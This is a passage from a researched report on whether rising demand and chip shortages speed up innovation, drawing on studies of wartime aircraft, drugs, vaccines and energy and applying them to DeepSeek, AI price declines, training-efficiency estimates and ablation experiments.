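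Many of these methods were already standard in the car industry, and the war led aircraft makers to adopt them much sooner. An AI developer at the frontier has fewer proven methods to borrow, so a similar shortage may help it less than it would help a developer that is behind. There is some evidence that the war also led to new ideas. Among plants that had been short of capacity, those with 10% more wartime production had about 1.3% more growth in patents over the following decade.

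### New drugs and vaccines

The drug industry offers a closer parallel to AI research, because a company must pay for most of the research before it sells anything. Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, used the aging of American baby boomers to test whether larger markets attract more innovation. As the boomers grew older, the market shrank for drugs that young people use and grew for drugs that middle-aged people use, for reasons unrelated to scientific progress.

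The researchers measured how much people of each age used each category of drug. Holding this pattern fixed, they calculated how each category's market would have changed through population and income alone. A 1% increase in this potential market led to about 4% more new non-generic drugs. For drugs with an active ingredient new to the United States, the increase was 4% to 6%.

These figures are so large partly because of how the researchers measured the market. Other data suggest that actual sales grew by about 4% when the potential market grew by 1%, so the number of new drugs rose roughly in proportion to sales. Schmookler found a similar pattern for investment and patents, but the cause is clearer for drugs. The number of drugs may still overstate progress, since the extra drugs a larger market attracts could be less useful than the rest.

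Drug companies responded to the market they expected years in advance. Approvals of drugs with new ingredients rose with both the current market size and the market size five years later. Research usually begins 10 to 15 years before approval, so Acemoglu and Linn conclude that companies reacted to demographic changes 10 to 20 years ahead. Companies could anticipate these changes because a population's age is easy to predict. Demand for AI is far less predictable, but AI developers may also have begun looking for savings before the largest spending started. If so, comparing progress before and after the boom would understate the effect of expected demand.

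Government decisions can change a market more abruptly. *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (Finkelstein, 2004) studied three American policies that made vaccines more profitable. In 1986 the government set up a fund to protect makers of several childhood vaccines from lawsuits. In 1991 health officials recommended hepatitis B vaccination for all infants, and in 1993 Medicare, the public insurance program for older people, began to cover flu vaccination. Officials wanted more people to receive existing vaccines, but the policies also rewarded companies that developed better ones.

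From 1983 to 1986, companies started an average of 0.5 clinical trials a year for each disease or group of diseases that the policies later affected. The policies added another 1.2 to 1.3 trials a year. Finkelstein compared these diseases with up to 26 others that the policies didn't affect, so a general rise in vaccine research can't explain the difference. There is also no sign that companies moved their work from the other diseases.

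The amount of money involved was modest. The hepatitis B and flu policies raised expected annual sales by an average of $308 million per vaccine, and an extra trial represented $16.2 million in expected research costs. The calculation is roughly:

1.2 × $16.2 million / $308 million = about 6 cents

Companies thus spent about 6 cents more on research for each additional dollar of annual sales. AI developers spend a much larger share of their budgets on research, so the exact figure is unlikely to apply to them. But it shows that research can respond clearly to demand while taking up only a small part of the new revenue.

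New clinical trials began about a year after a policy took effect, but new approvals did not increase during the first six years, then rose by 0.3 to 0.4 a year for each disease. Finkelstein found no detectable increase in animal trials or patents, two indicators of early research. The new demand seems to have brought existing ideas into testing more than it produced new ones. More than half of the extra trials were for combined vaccines, which usually require a smaller technical advance than a new vaccine against a single disease.

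AI spending could follow a similar pattern. Developers can test a known idea for cheaper inference within months and deploy it immediately, without years of clinical trials. A completely new way to train models might depend less on current revenue. Higher demand can also lead companies to fund work that adds little. Finkelstein judged the new research on several of the diseases to be socially wasteful because it mostly helped companies take sales from one another.

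### Higher energy prices

Energy prices provide a test of induced innovation, Hicks's idea that when an input becomes expensive, inventors find ways to use less of it. Popp (2002), in *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, studied US patents from 1970 to 1994 and found that higher prices led to more energy-saving inventions. In the long run, a 10% rise in energy prices increased the share of patents for energy technologies by about 3.5%. More than half of this response came within five years.

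Existing knowledge also had a strong effect. Popp used citations between patents to estimate how useful earlier inventions were to later inventors, and found more innovation where the earlier work was more useful. High prices give inventors a reason to look for savings, but inventors are more likely to succeed when they have good ideas to build on.

New technology also takes time to replace other ways of saving energy. In a simulation of a 10% energy tax, Popp (1998) found that companies would at first save energy mainly by using other inputs instead. Later, new technology would save much more, because each year's research adds to what inventors already know. Developers facing a shortage of AI chips could respond in a similar order, limiting use or choosing smaller models at first and finding better methods later.

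Recent research on electricity also suggests a fairly strong response. Dugoua and Gerarden (2023), in *Induced Innovation, Inventors, and the Energy Transition*, estimate that patents for clean electricity would rise by about a third if the price of natural gas rose by the estimated cost of the damage from its carbon emissions. But very few inventors work on both clean and fossil energy, so companies can't easily move people from one to the other. AI researchers can probably switch more easily between making models better and making them cheaper, since both involve similar skills.

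Such a switch could speed up efficiency gains without speeding up overall progress. Acemoglu and Linn describe an earlier study of air conditioners sold at the American department store Sears. Between 1960 and 1980, the air conditioners became much cheaper but hardly more energy-efficient. Between 1980 and 1990, after energy prices had risen, their efficiency improved a lot while their price hardly fell.

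### DeepSeek and the chip export controls

In October 2022 the United States banned the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China. Many observers later argued that the resulting shortage had pushed Chinese developers to find more efficient methods. The aircraft plants were also short of capacity, but that was because their orders had surged, and the government helped pay for new equipment. The export controls reduced supply without adding demand. They gave Chinese developers a reason to economize but also left them fewer chips for research.

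The best-known example is the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Its V3 model, released in December 2024, performed about as well as some leading American models at an apparently much lower cost. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), training took 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, which works out to about two months. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.6 million. This figure excludes earlier research and experiments, staff, and the purchase of the chips, so it isn't the full cost of developing the model.

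V3 saved computation mainly by using only a small part of the model at a time. It has 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned, but uses only 37 billion of them for each word or part of a word (a token). A standard rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per active parameter per token. The results for V3 and for Llama 3.1 405B, which the American company Meta had released five months earlier, are:

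V3: 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion tokens = 3.3 × 10^24 operations

Llama: 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion tokens = 3.8 × 10^25 operations

Llama needed more than 11 times as much computation, although V3 did better on most of the tests that DeepSeek reported. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which makes each operation faster. It compressed what the model stores about earlier text, so the model needs less memory when it answers requests.

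Some of DeepSeek's methods were a direct response to the export controls. Nvidia had designed the H800 for China, with slower connections between chips than the H100 that American companies could buy. DeepSeek therefore limited how many machines each token could be sent to, reserved part of every chip for communication, and had the chips calculate and exchange data at the same time. These methods mainly compensated for the slower connections, so a company with H100s would gain less from them.

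The larger savings are harder to credit to the controls. In 2017, Google researchers described language models that use only some of their parameters at a time, and Nvidia had built support for 8-bit arithmetic into its chips before DeepSeek existed. DeepSeek improved both methods and made them work together on a large scale. The shortage may have encouraged this work, but an ordinary wish to save money would have too.

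Efficiency was also improving quickly elsewhere. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued that V3 was roughly on trend. He estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of performance was falling about fourfold a year. V3 was also somewhat weaker than the best American models, which he counted as another factor of two, so the trend would predict a model that cost an eighth as much as American models from a year earlier. Amodei competes with DeepSeek and supports the controls, and American companies have not published the figures needed to check his argument.

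V3 looks far more unusual when compared with Llama. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, five months should bring a gain of about 1.6-fold, not 11-fold. But much of the gap exists because Meta chose a simpler design, which used all of its parameters for every token, over a known method that was more efficient. V3 was a large advance on the best open American model, but probably a much smaller one on the best private models.

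DeepSeek also had more chips than one might expect under the export controls. High-Flyer had bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before the controls began, and Chinese companies could legally buy the H800 until late 2023. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had access to about 50,000 chips of the same generation as the H100. But DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips rather than a lack of money. Even with a stockpile, a company that expects trouble replacing its chips has good reason to use them carefully.

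The third complication is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Suppose one company spends $100 million to develop a model, and another spends $5 million to train a nearly equal one on the first model's answers. The second company seems to be 20 times as efficient, but it could not have trained its model this way without the first company's work. People disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers.

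*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (Reuters, November 2026) cites an unnamed US official who said Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. It also cites two people familiar with Chinese developers who called distillation one factor among several. Neither view comes with a measurement, so the size of the effect remains unknown.

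The evidence from Chinese developers as a group is also inconclusive. Epoch AI reported in January 2025 that the computation used to train leading Chinese language models had grown about threefold a year since late 2021, compared with fivefold elsewhere. Yet the best Chinese models have stayed within months of the American frontier. If American efficiency tripled each year, Chinese efficiency would have had to grow about fivefold for the gap to stay the same. Scarcity could explain such faster gains, but so could learning from the leaders' methods and outputs.

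A fair test would compare Chinese developers with similar companies that were also behind but could buy all the chips they wanted. The closest match is the American company xAI. Like DeepSeek, it started in 2023, and by late 2024 it had built a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips to catch up. This fits the idea that companies choose scale when they have plenty of chips and efficiency when they don't. But xAI also had far more money, and a single pair of companies can't show what caused the difference. DeepSeek's work can't be compared before and after the controls either, because the company did not exist before them.

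Shortages can also slow research. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had delayed a new model after struggling to train it on chips from the Chinese company Huawei. Engineers who spend months adapting their software to unfamiliar chips have less time to look for better methods.

The aircraft plants are better evidence than DeepSeek that a shortage can raise efficiency, though rising orders also paid for the effort. Evidence that demand encourages innovation is stronger because it comes from several industries and from changes that had little to do with technology. The response took about a year in aircraft plants and vaccine trials, several years for energy patents, and a decade or more for new drugs. Better AI software should arrive near the fast end of this range because developers can test and release it within months. New chips and the factories to make them will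 take longer.

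## AI prices and efficiency while spending rose

AI became much cheaper to use while investment in it boomed. From 2024 to 2025, the price of a given level of performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Better methods seem to account for a factor of about three, though estimates of efficiency vary enormously. The best models, however, became more expensive to run. In 2026, prices kept falling even though heavy spending pushed up the cost of memory chips and other hardware.

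### The price of a fixed benchmark score

The price per token is a poor measure of how cheap AI has become. Models differ in quality, and newer ones often write long chains of reasoning before they answer, so a model with a lower price per token can cost more per answer. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates the cost of running a whole benchmark, a standard test for comparing models. It multiplies the number of tokens each model used, taken from Epoch AI's records, by the lowest price any provider charged at the time, taken from archived web pages of the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

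The prices run from April 2024 to November 2025 and cover three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions), a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition, and SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software). GPQA Diamond has the most data, with 138 prices for 93 models. SWE-bench Verified has the least, with 21 prices for 19 models. For each benchmark, the researchers fitted an equation of this form:

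log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time

Price is the cost of running the benchmark once. The logit of a score is ln(score / (1 − score)), which accounts for the fact that going from 90% to 95% is usually harder than going from 50% to 55%. The key number is β₂, which measures how fast price changes each year for models with the same score. For instance, if β₂ is −1.67, the price falls by a factor of e^1.67, or 5.3, each year.

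The main analysis leaves out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price, because a cost-conscious buyer would have no reason to choose it. For the remaining models, the price at fixed performance fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond, 11.7 on AIME and 4.7 on SWE-bench Verified. The 90% intervals for the first two benchmarks are wide, roughly 2 to 12 and 5 to 26. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified uses only 13 data points, and its interval includes the possibility that prices did not fall.

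How fast prices fell also depended on the level of performance. On GPQA Diamond, the price of reaching the highest scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that developers of stronger models may make more use of distillation and of designs like DeepSeek's, which run only part of the model at a time.

These declines are much smaller than an earlier estimate by Cottier and colleagues, who found that token prices at fixed performance fell by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year. Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons for the difference. They counted the extra tokens that newer models use, they had almost ten times as many models per benchmark, and their data start a year later. The studies differ too much in method to establish that the decline slowed. If prices did fall faster in 2023, the decline slowed as spending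 grew, which is the opposite of what one would expect if spending drives efficiency.

### Better methods, cheaper chips and thinner margins

Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at open-weight models to remove the effect of profit margins. Any company with suitable chips can run these models because their developers publish the parameters. Competitors can therefore undercut a host that charges far more than its costs, so prices should stay close to the cost of computation. The price of open-weight models at fixed performance fell by a factor of 4.6 a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7 on AIME. There is no comparable figure for SWE-bench Verified because almost none of the models with results on it were open-weight.

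The researchers then removed the effect of better chips. They assumed that the same computation costs 30% less each year, so that $1 of computation costs $0.70 a year later. Chips alone would therefore cut prices by a factor of 1/0.7, or 1.43. Dividing by this leaves the contribution of better methods:

GPQA Diamond: 4.6 / 1.43 = 3.2

AIME: 4.7 / 1.43 = 3.3

This is the source of the estimate that AI methods become about three times as efficient each year. "Methods" here includes better training data, distillation and new model designs as well as algorithms. The researchers cite an estimate that chip performance per dollar rises 30%, which would cut costs by only 23%. Methods would then become about 3.5 times as efficient each year, but the difference is small compared with the margin of error.

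The remaining gap between open-weight models and the full sample gives a rough idea of how much competition contributed:

GPQA Diamond: 1.15 (competition) × 1.43 (chips) × 3.2 (methods) = about 5.3

AIME: 2.5 (competition) × 1.43 (chips) × 3.3 (methods) = about 11.7

On AIME, competition may have lowered prices more than better chips did. Gundlach and colleagues also noticed that prices dropped suddenly for private models with middling GPQA Diamond scores. Open-weight models had no such drop, which again suggests that companies cut their margins.

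The threefold figure depends heavily on which models the analysis includes. Across all open-weight models, the price fell 2.7-fold a year on AIME but only 1.2-fold on GPQA Diamond, which is less than the drop expected from better chips alone. Gundlach and colleagues reply that many developers aim for speed or for abilities that these benchmarks don't measure. That is plausible, but leaving out later models that did not improve also tends to make the trend steeper. Even for the selected models, the 90% interval for progress in methods is about 1.5 to 7 on GPQA Diamond and 1.4 to 8 on AIME.

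For comparison, the researchers cite a study by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, which found a 3.1-fold gain in the energy efficiency of models from 2023 to 2025, or only about 1.8-fold a year, after allowing for better hardware.

### Why the best models cost more to run

Reaching a given score became cheaper, but the cost of running the best available model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, depending on the benchmark. An example with invented figures shows how both can happen.

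| Model | Score | Tokens used | Price per million tokens | Cost of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model, first year | 50% | 1 million | $10 | $10 |
| Cheap model, second year | 50% | 2 million | $1 | $2 |
| Best model, second year | 75% | 10 million | $5 | $50 |

The price of a 50% score has fallen by four fifths. The price of the best score has risen fivefold because the new record-setting model uses ten times as many tokens, though each token is cheaper. The actual estimate of 3 to 18 is rough because it comes from only seven record-setting models on GPQA Diamond and five on each of the other benchmarks.

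Some apparent technical progress comes from spending more on each answer. Among the selected models, scores on GPQA Diamond rose at a rate that would take a model from 50% to 79% in a year. With the cost of running the benchmark held constant, the model would reach only 66%. About half of the progress, measured on the logit scale, therefore coincided with higher running costs. Holding cost constant slowed progress by only 15% on AIME and 19% on SWE-bench Verified.

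At the extreme, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model on the reasoning test ARC-AGI. Developers offered both the same performance for less money and better performance at a higher cost. A company's total spending can therefore rise steeply while its methods become more efficient.

### How quickly training has become more efficient

Training efficiency is separate from the cost of running a finished model. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) gives the best-known estimate. Using 231 language models, it found that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance halved about every eight months (95% interval of 5 to 14 months), which is a gain of 2^(12/8), or 2.8-fold, a year.

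A later post in Epoch AI's newsletter, which gives its author's own views, compares this estimate with three from 2025: one by Scher, one by Ho and colleagues, and one by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker. All four deal mainly with pre-training, the first and traditionally largest stage of training. The wide range for the 2024 estimate comes from a later recalculation with more data.

| Estimate | Annual gain in training efficiency | Range |
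|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3× | 2× to 40× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main method | 6× | 2× to 50× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, direct comparison of models | 10× | 2× to 400× |
| Scher, 2025 | 20× | 2× to 200× |

The post gives a personal best guess of 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. It includes post-training, the later stage in which developers teach models to reason and follow instructions. With training computation growing fivefold a year, effective compute could be growing anywhere from 10-fold to 250-fold a year across that range.

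One way to measure training efficiency is to track the least computation any model has used to reach a given level of performance. Few models reach any given level, and developers often keep their training computation secret, so the result can depend heavily on a single pair of models. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training computation. If that gain repeated every month for a year, efficiency would rise by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million. But the gap may reflect longstanding differences between the two companies' methods rather than a month of progress.

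A comparison over a longer period is more informative. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about as much training computation as GPT-3 did in 2020, but scored far higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The newsletter post calculates an efficiency gain of 2 to 5 times a year from this and the scores of other GPT models. Gains of several times a year are therefore plausible, though a single comparison can't establish the rate.

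### Whitfill's objection

Ho and colleagues (2024) instead fitted a statistical model to many AI models at once, assuming that methods improve steadily over time and that all developers have equally good methods at any moment. Whitfill (2025) argues in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that the second assumption could badly distort the result.

Suppose two developers release equally good models in the same year, but one has better methods and uses a tenth as much training data. A researcher who can't see the difference in methods will conclude that ten times as much data brings almost no benefit. When models later improve, the researcher will attribute too little of the improvement to larger training runs and too much to better methods.

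Whitfill's simplified version of the model shows where the error enters:

ln L = constant − β × ln D − β_year × t − β × ε

Here L is the model's prediction error, D is the amount of training data and t is time. Ho and colleagues could not observe the last term, ε, which describes how far a developer's methods are ahead of or behind the average for that year. The estimated rate of progress is β_year / β. If developers with better methods tend to use less data, the estimate of β is too low and the estimated rate of progress is too high.

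Experiments that change only the amount of data, with methods held fixed, put β at about 0.37. Ho and colleagues' estimate was about 0.04, so Whitfill's first-pass calculation is that they overstated the rate of progress about ninefold. Applied to a threefold annual gain, this correction would be drastic:

3^(1/9) = 1.13

Training efficiency would then improve by only 13% a year.

Whitfill stresses that the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. The bias could also be in the opposite direction, because companies with the best methods may also have the largest datasets. In simulations with a true rate of 45% a year, the estimated rate was 16.5% when better methods were paired with more data and 93% when they were paired with less. The newsletter post, whose author worked on the 2024 estimate, nevertheless calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

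A rate as low as 13% a year is hard to reconcile with the comparison between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b. It would give less than a twofold gain over five years, whereas even the low end of the newsletter author's calculation, a doubling each year, gives a 32-fold gain. The objection is a good reason to distrust any precise figure, but probably not a reason to think that progress has been slow.

### Better data as a source of efficiency

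At a high estimate of 10-fold a year, training would have become about a million times as efficient in the almost six years between the releases of OpenAI's GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Yet the two models' designs are not radically different. One explanation, from the newsletter post, is that much of the gain came from better training data. Some methods also improve efficiency more in larger training runs, so gains from greater scale can be mistaken for gains from new ideas.

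Developers once trained models mostly on loosely filtered web pages. They now select and process text much more carefully and use existing models to write large amounts of new training material. Distillation, in which one model learns from another, can save much of the computation needed for training. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of the model it learned from and needed 3% as much training computation.

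But the usual measure of training efficiency leaves out the cost of producing the data, including the computation that went into the older model. Suppose a developer once needed $100 million of computation to train a model, and can now reach the same performance with $20 million of computation and $50 million of purchased data. By the usual measure, training has become five times as efficient, but the total cost has fallen only from $100 million to $70 million. The saving is larger if the developer can reuse the data for several models.

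Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion, and the same author reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are spending billions on data-related costs. Buying better data is probably one way that spending raises measured efficiency. It also means that the computation needed for a given level of performance can fall much faster than the full cost of developing a model.

### Prices in 2026

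Prices kept falling in 2026, though the newest figures measure what customers paid on average rather than the price of fixed performance. List prices can change abruptly. On June 26 OpenAI announced a small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, at $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. On July 30 it cut both prices by 80% (Woolf 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*).

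Better chips can hardly explain an 80% price cut in five weeks. OpenAI may have found a cheaper way to run Luna, but competition is more likely to be the main cause. Woolf points out that at its old price, Luna would have compared poorly with DeepSeek V4 Pro in OpenAI's own chart of quality and cost.

Ramp, a company that helps businesses manage their spending, tracks what its American customers pay for AI. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* that the average price per million tokens fell 41%, from $1.15 in March to $0.68 in early September. Ramp's chief economist, Ara Kharazian, attributed this partly to price cuts and partly to customers switching to simpler models. The most advanced models' share of usage fell from about 53% in early August to 45% by September.

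The average price per token then fell another 21% in a single month, according to *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026). Switching away from the most advanced models doesn't seem to explain this drop. Their share of spending rose from 67.7% to 69.5% in October, while total AI spending rose by 1.65%. If the price per token in each group had stayed the same, customers would have bought about 4% more tokens from advanced models and 4% fewer from the rest, which would have raised the average price. Customers therefore probably paid less per token within at least one of the two groups, through lower list prices or a cheaper mix of models and tokens.

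The mix of tokens matters because providers charge much less for text that a model has recently processed and stored, known as cached input. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026), a report by a service that connects customers to many different models, finds that new input costs nearly 8 times as much as cached input, and output 28 times as much. AI agents reread earlier text at every step, so they use a lot of cached input. Suppose cached input costs $1 per million tokens, new input $8 and output $28. The average price for two mixes of cached input, new input and output would be:

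50%, 40% and 10%: 0.5 + 3.2 + 2.8 = $6.50

90%, 9% and 1%: 0.9 + 0.72 + 0.28 = $1.90

The average falls by 71% without any change in prices.

OpenRouter's average price per token fell by 84% between early January and late November. Open-weight models, which are usually cheaper, increased their share of tokens from 31% to 78% over roughly the same period. The average price per million tokens fell from $1.00 in early January to $0.12 in early November for accounts that behave like agents, and from $0.82 to $0.41 for accounts that behave like people. The smaller drop is probably closer to the price change for similar use, though some of these customers will also have moved to cheaper models.

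The decline seems to have continued into late November. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that the average price of large AI models, weighted by use, fell 39% from October.

Such averages can also understate progress, because a cheap model in late 2026 may outperform an expensive one from the year before. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, chose not to publish a token price series. They note that prices need adjusting for quality and include the provider's markup, and that large customers may pay different rates under private contracts.

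### Costs that the boom pushes up

AI itself became cheaper, but Carollo and colleagues report rising prices for data center inputs, especially memory chips. They expect further increases for a time because demand exceeds production capacity. The increases so far have been large enough to raise overall US inflation.

Memory is a particular problem because AI chips need a fast type called high-bandwidth memory, and two Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, dominate its production. Soto and colleagues describe memory as an increasingly binding constraint. In June, Semafor's *AI investment increasingly shapes global economy* (2026) reported that memory prices were likely to rise another 40% to 50% in the following quarter.

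Prices have also changed direction for a much wider range of equipment. Prices for video and information-processing equipment fell by 6.5% a year from 2015 to 2019 but were up 12.2% through July 2026, according to a Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis study described in The News International's *AI hardware demand adds 0.4% to US inflation* (2026). The study attributes the increase more to AI demand than to tariffs.

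Soto and colleagues show that each new generation of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computation, has delivered much more computation per dollar. But their comparison is by release date, so it does not show what a customer pays for computing time today. EconoTimes reports that GPU rental prices rose in November, the same month the average price of AI models fell by 39%. Providers that rent their chips must have become more efficient, sold a cheaper mix of services or accepted lower profit margins.

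The AI buildout is raising the prices American consumers pay for electricity and laptops, according to the Associated Press' *Massive AI buildout poses latest inflation threat* (2026). For AI companies, the price of electricity matters less than the price of chips. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates that power for AI computing in the United States cost about $12 billion in 2025, or 5% of the $219 billion rental value of that computing, so doubling electricity prices would raise the cost of computation by about 5%. Difficulty getting enough power is a more serious problem because it can leave finished chips idle.

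These increases are small next to a threefold annual gain from better methods. Suppose AI hardware followed the equipment prices in the Minneapolis study. The cost of a fixed task after a year, as a share of its starting level, would be:

With the old trend in equipment prices: 0.935 / 3 = 31%

With the 2026 increase: 1.122 / 3 = 37%

The cost would still fall by 63%, compared with 69% under the old trend. But if methods improved by only 13% a year, as Whitfill's first-pass correction implies for training, higher equipment prices would cancel almost the entire gain. How much the boom's effect on input prices matters therefore depends on the pace of efficiency gains, which is disputed.

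So far, the savings have not lowered inflation in the wider economy. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) finds that AI is adding to price pressures, and that although it might eventually lower inflation, this effect is not yet evident.

### Spending, capacity and output

Korinek and McKelvey jointly estimated spending, computing capacity and efficiency for the United States. They calculated how many hours of chip time the electricity used by AI data centers could power, then valued those hours at rental rates. Their spending figures therefore measure the use of computing rather than capital expenditure. They expressed the computation as an equivalent number of Nvidia's H100 chips.

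| Measure for the United States | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Growth in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI computing | $37 billion | $90 billion | $219 billion | 2.4× |
| Computation, in H100 equivalents | 1.1 million | 3.4 million | 10.7 million | 3.1× |
| Quality-adjusted output (2023 = 1) | 1 | 24 | 567 | 24× |

Computation grew faster than spending because newer chips provide more computation per dollar. Dividing the annual growth factor for computation (3.1) by the one for spending (2.4) gives a gain of about 30% a year. The calculation assumes that the rental price of each type of chip never changes, so it doesn't account for shortages that make existing chips more expensive.

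Output grew much faster still because Korinek and McKelvey adjusted it for quality. For inference, they used the lowest token prices on OpenRouter at each level of performance, which fell 35-fold a year. Because answers to benchmark questions also became about 2.2 times as long each year, they reduced this to a 16-fold fall in the price of the output. For training and research, they used the estimate by Ho and colleagues that efficiency rises about threefold a year. The results for 2025 are:

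Inference: 2.4 (spending) × 16 (lower prices) = about 39

Training: 3.1 (computation) × 2.8 (better methods) = about 9

Korinek and McKelvey had no data on how computing was divided between inference and training, so they assumed an equal split. Under that assumption, these figures combine to give 24-fold growth.

The result is very sensitive to the price adjustment. If the price of inference at fixed performance fell 5.3-fold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues found on GPQA Diamond, inference output would have grown about 13-fold instead of 39-fold. The adjustment also assumes that profit margins stayed about the same, so a price war would look like extra output. Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that a model that scores twice as well on a benchmark isn't necessarily twice as useful.

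These estimates show how much of the growth in AI output comes from more computing and how much from the assumed gains in quality. But they can't show whether spending made AI more efficient, because Korinek and McKelvey took the efficiency trends from other studies and applied the same rates to 2024 and 2025. If spending had stayed flat in 2025, the calculation would still have included a 16-fold gain for inference and a threefold gain for training.

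### Spending and efficiency rose together

Spending on AI computing more than doubled each year while AI methods became more efficient. As with older technologies, this doesn't show which caused the other, since better and cheaper models also attract customers and investors.

If the boom had made efficiency improve faster, the pace should have increased after spending rose. Ho and colleagues' 2024 study estimated an improvement of about threefold a year for models from 2012 to 2023, mostly before the boom. Several later estimates are higher, and the newsletter post that compares them says progress may have sped up in recent years. But some of the newer studies use different methods and include some gains from post-training, which Ho and colleagues left out. For inference prices, the comparison with Cottier and colleagues suggests a slowdown.

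The available estimates are also too imprecise to reveal even a large effect. If the boom had doubled the growth rate of training efficiency, computation needs would have fallen ninefold a year instead of threefold. Both rates are well within the newsletter's range of 2 to 50.

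## Controlled experiments on training methods

Estimates based on released models can't fully separate better methods from better data and larger training runs, because developers change all three at once. Researchers can isolate the effect of a change by training many small models and changing one thing at a time. In such experiments, most improvements save little computation. The largest savings come from a few methods whose advantage grows with the size of the training run, so part of the measured progress may depend on ever larger runs. But these experiments used very small models, and people with tiny budgets have also found large savings.

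### Removing one improvement at a time

In an ablation, researchers retrain a model without one improvement and measure how much more computation it needs to reach the same performance. The improvement's compute-equivalent gain is the computation needed without it divided by the computation needed with it. If a model needs 150 units without the improvement and 100 with it, the gain is 1.5.

Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that training efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) used ablations to look for the sources of that gain. Gundlach also led the study of benchmark prices, but this one covers only training. The test model was a Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and had only 3.6 million parameters. The researchers measured performance by loss, a model's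 average error in predicting the next token.

| Change to the model or its training | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the model's internal signals before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| A newer method of adjusting the parameters (AdamW instead of SGD) | 1.67 |
| A newer way to represent word order | 1.44 |
| A newer activation function, the formula that transforms signals inside a layer | 1.17 |
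| A different schedule for the size of training steps | under 1.05 |

Together, these changes saved much less than their separate results suggest. When the researchers reversed four of the later improvements at once, they found a combined gain of only 1.33×, while multiplying the separate gains predicts 3.55×. They also compared a modern Transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the design that Transformers replaced. The combined gain was 7.9×, while multiplication predicts 21.7×. Reading the training curves differently gives 2.7× and 5.9×, still well below the predictions.

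Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the parts of a model work best with each other. An antique engine might run worse in a modern car than in its original car, so a test that swaps only the engine would exaggerate how much engines have improved. Adding up the results of separate ablations can exaggerate progress in AI for the same reason.

The researchers did not test everything. From other studies they took rough gains of 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, which like DeepSeek's use only part of the model at a time, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of dividing text into tokens. Even with these, the total at small scale is far below 22,000:

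7.9 × 2 × 3 × 1.6 = about 76

### Gains that grow with scale

To look for the missing progress, Gundlach and colleagues trained each design at many sizes, up to 29 million parameters for Transformers and 20.5 million for LSTMs. The results closely followed these formulas:

Transformer: loss = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: loss = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Here C is the number of operations in the training run, and 1.9 is the loss that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. The Transformer's larger exponent means that it gains more from each increase in computation. To match a Transformer trained with C operations, an LSTM needs a number of operations proportional to:

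C^(0.093/0.067) = C^1.39

The Transformer's advantage is therefore proportional to C^0.39, so it grows about 2.4-fold with each tenfold increase in the size of the training run. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer at the loss used for the ablations, and 29 times as much at a lower loss. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2017 gives a factor of about 77.

An early Transformer had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern 0.093, so the improvements made to Transformers since 2017 save about the same proportion of computation at every size.

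One other improvement, a better way to divide computation between a larger model and more training data, did depend on scale. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any increase in computation into a larger model. With 100 times as much computation, a developer who followed this advice would train a model 29 times as large on 3.5 times as much data. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that both should grow about tenfold instead, and trained a model called Chinchilla this way. Following the older advice wastes little computation in small runs but much more in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this effect from published formulas rather than testing it, and it is unclear how many developers followed the older advice.

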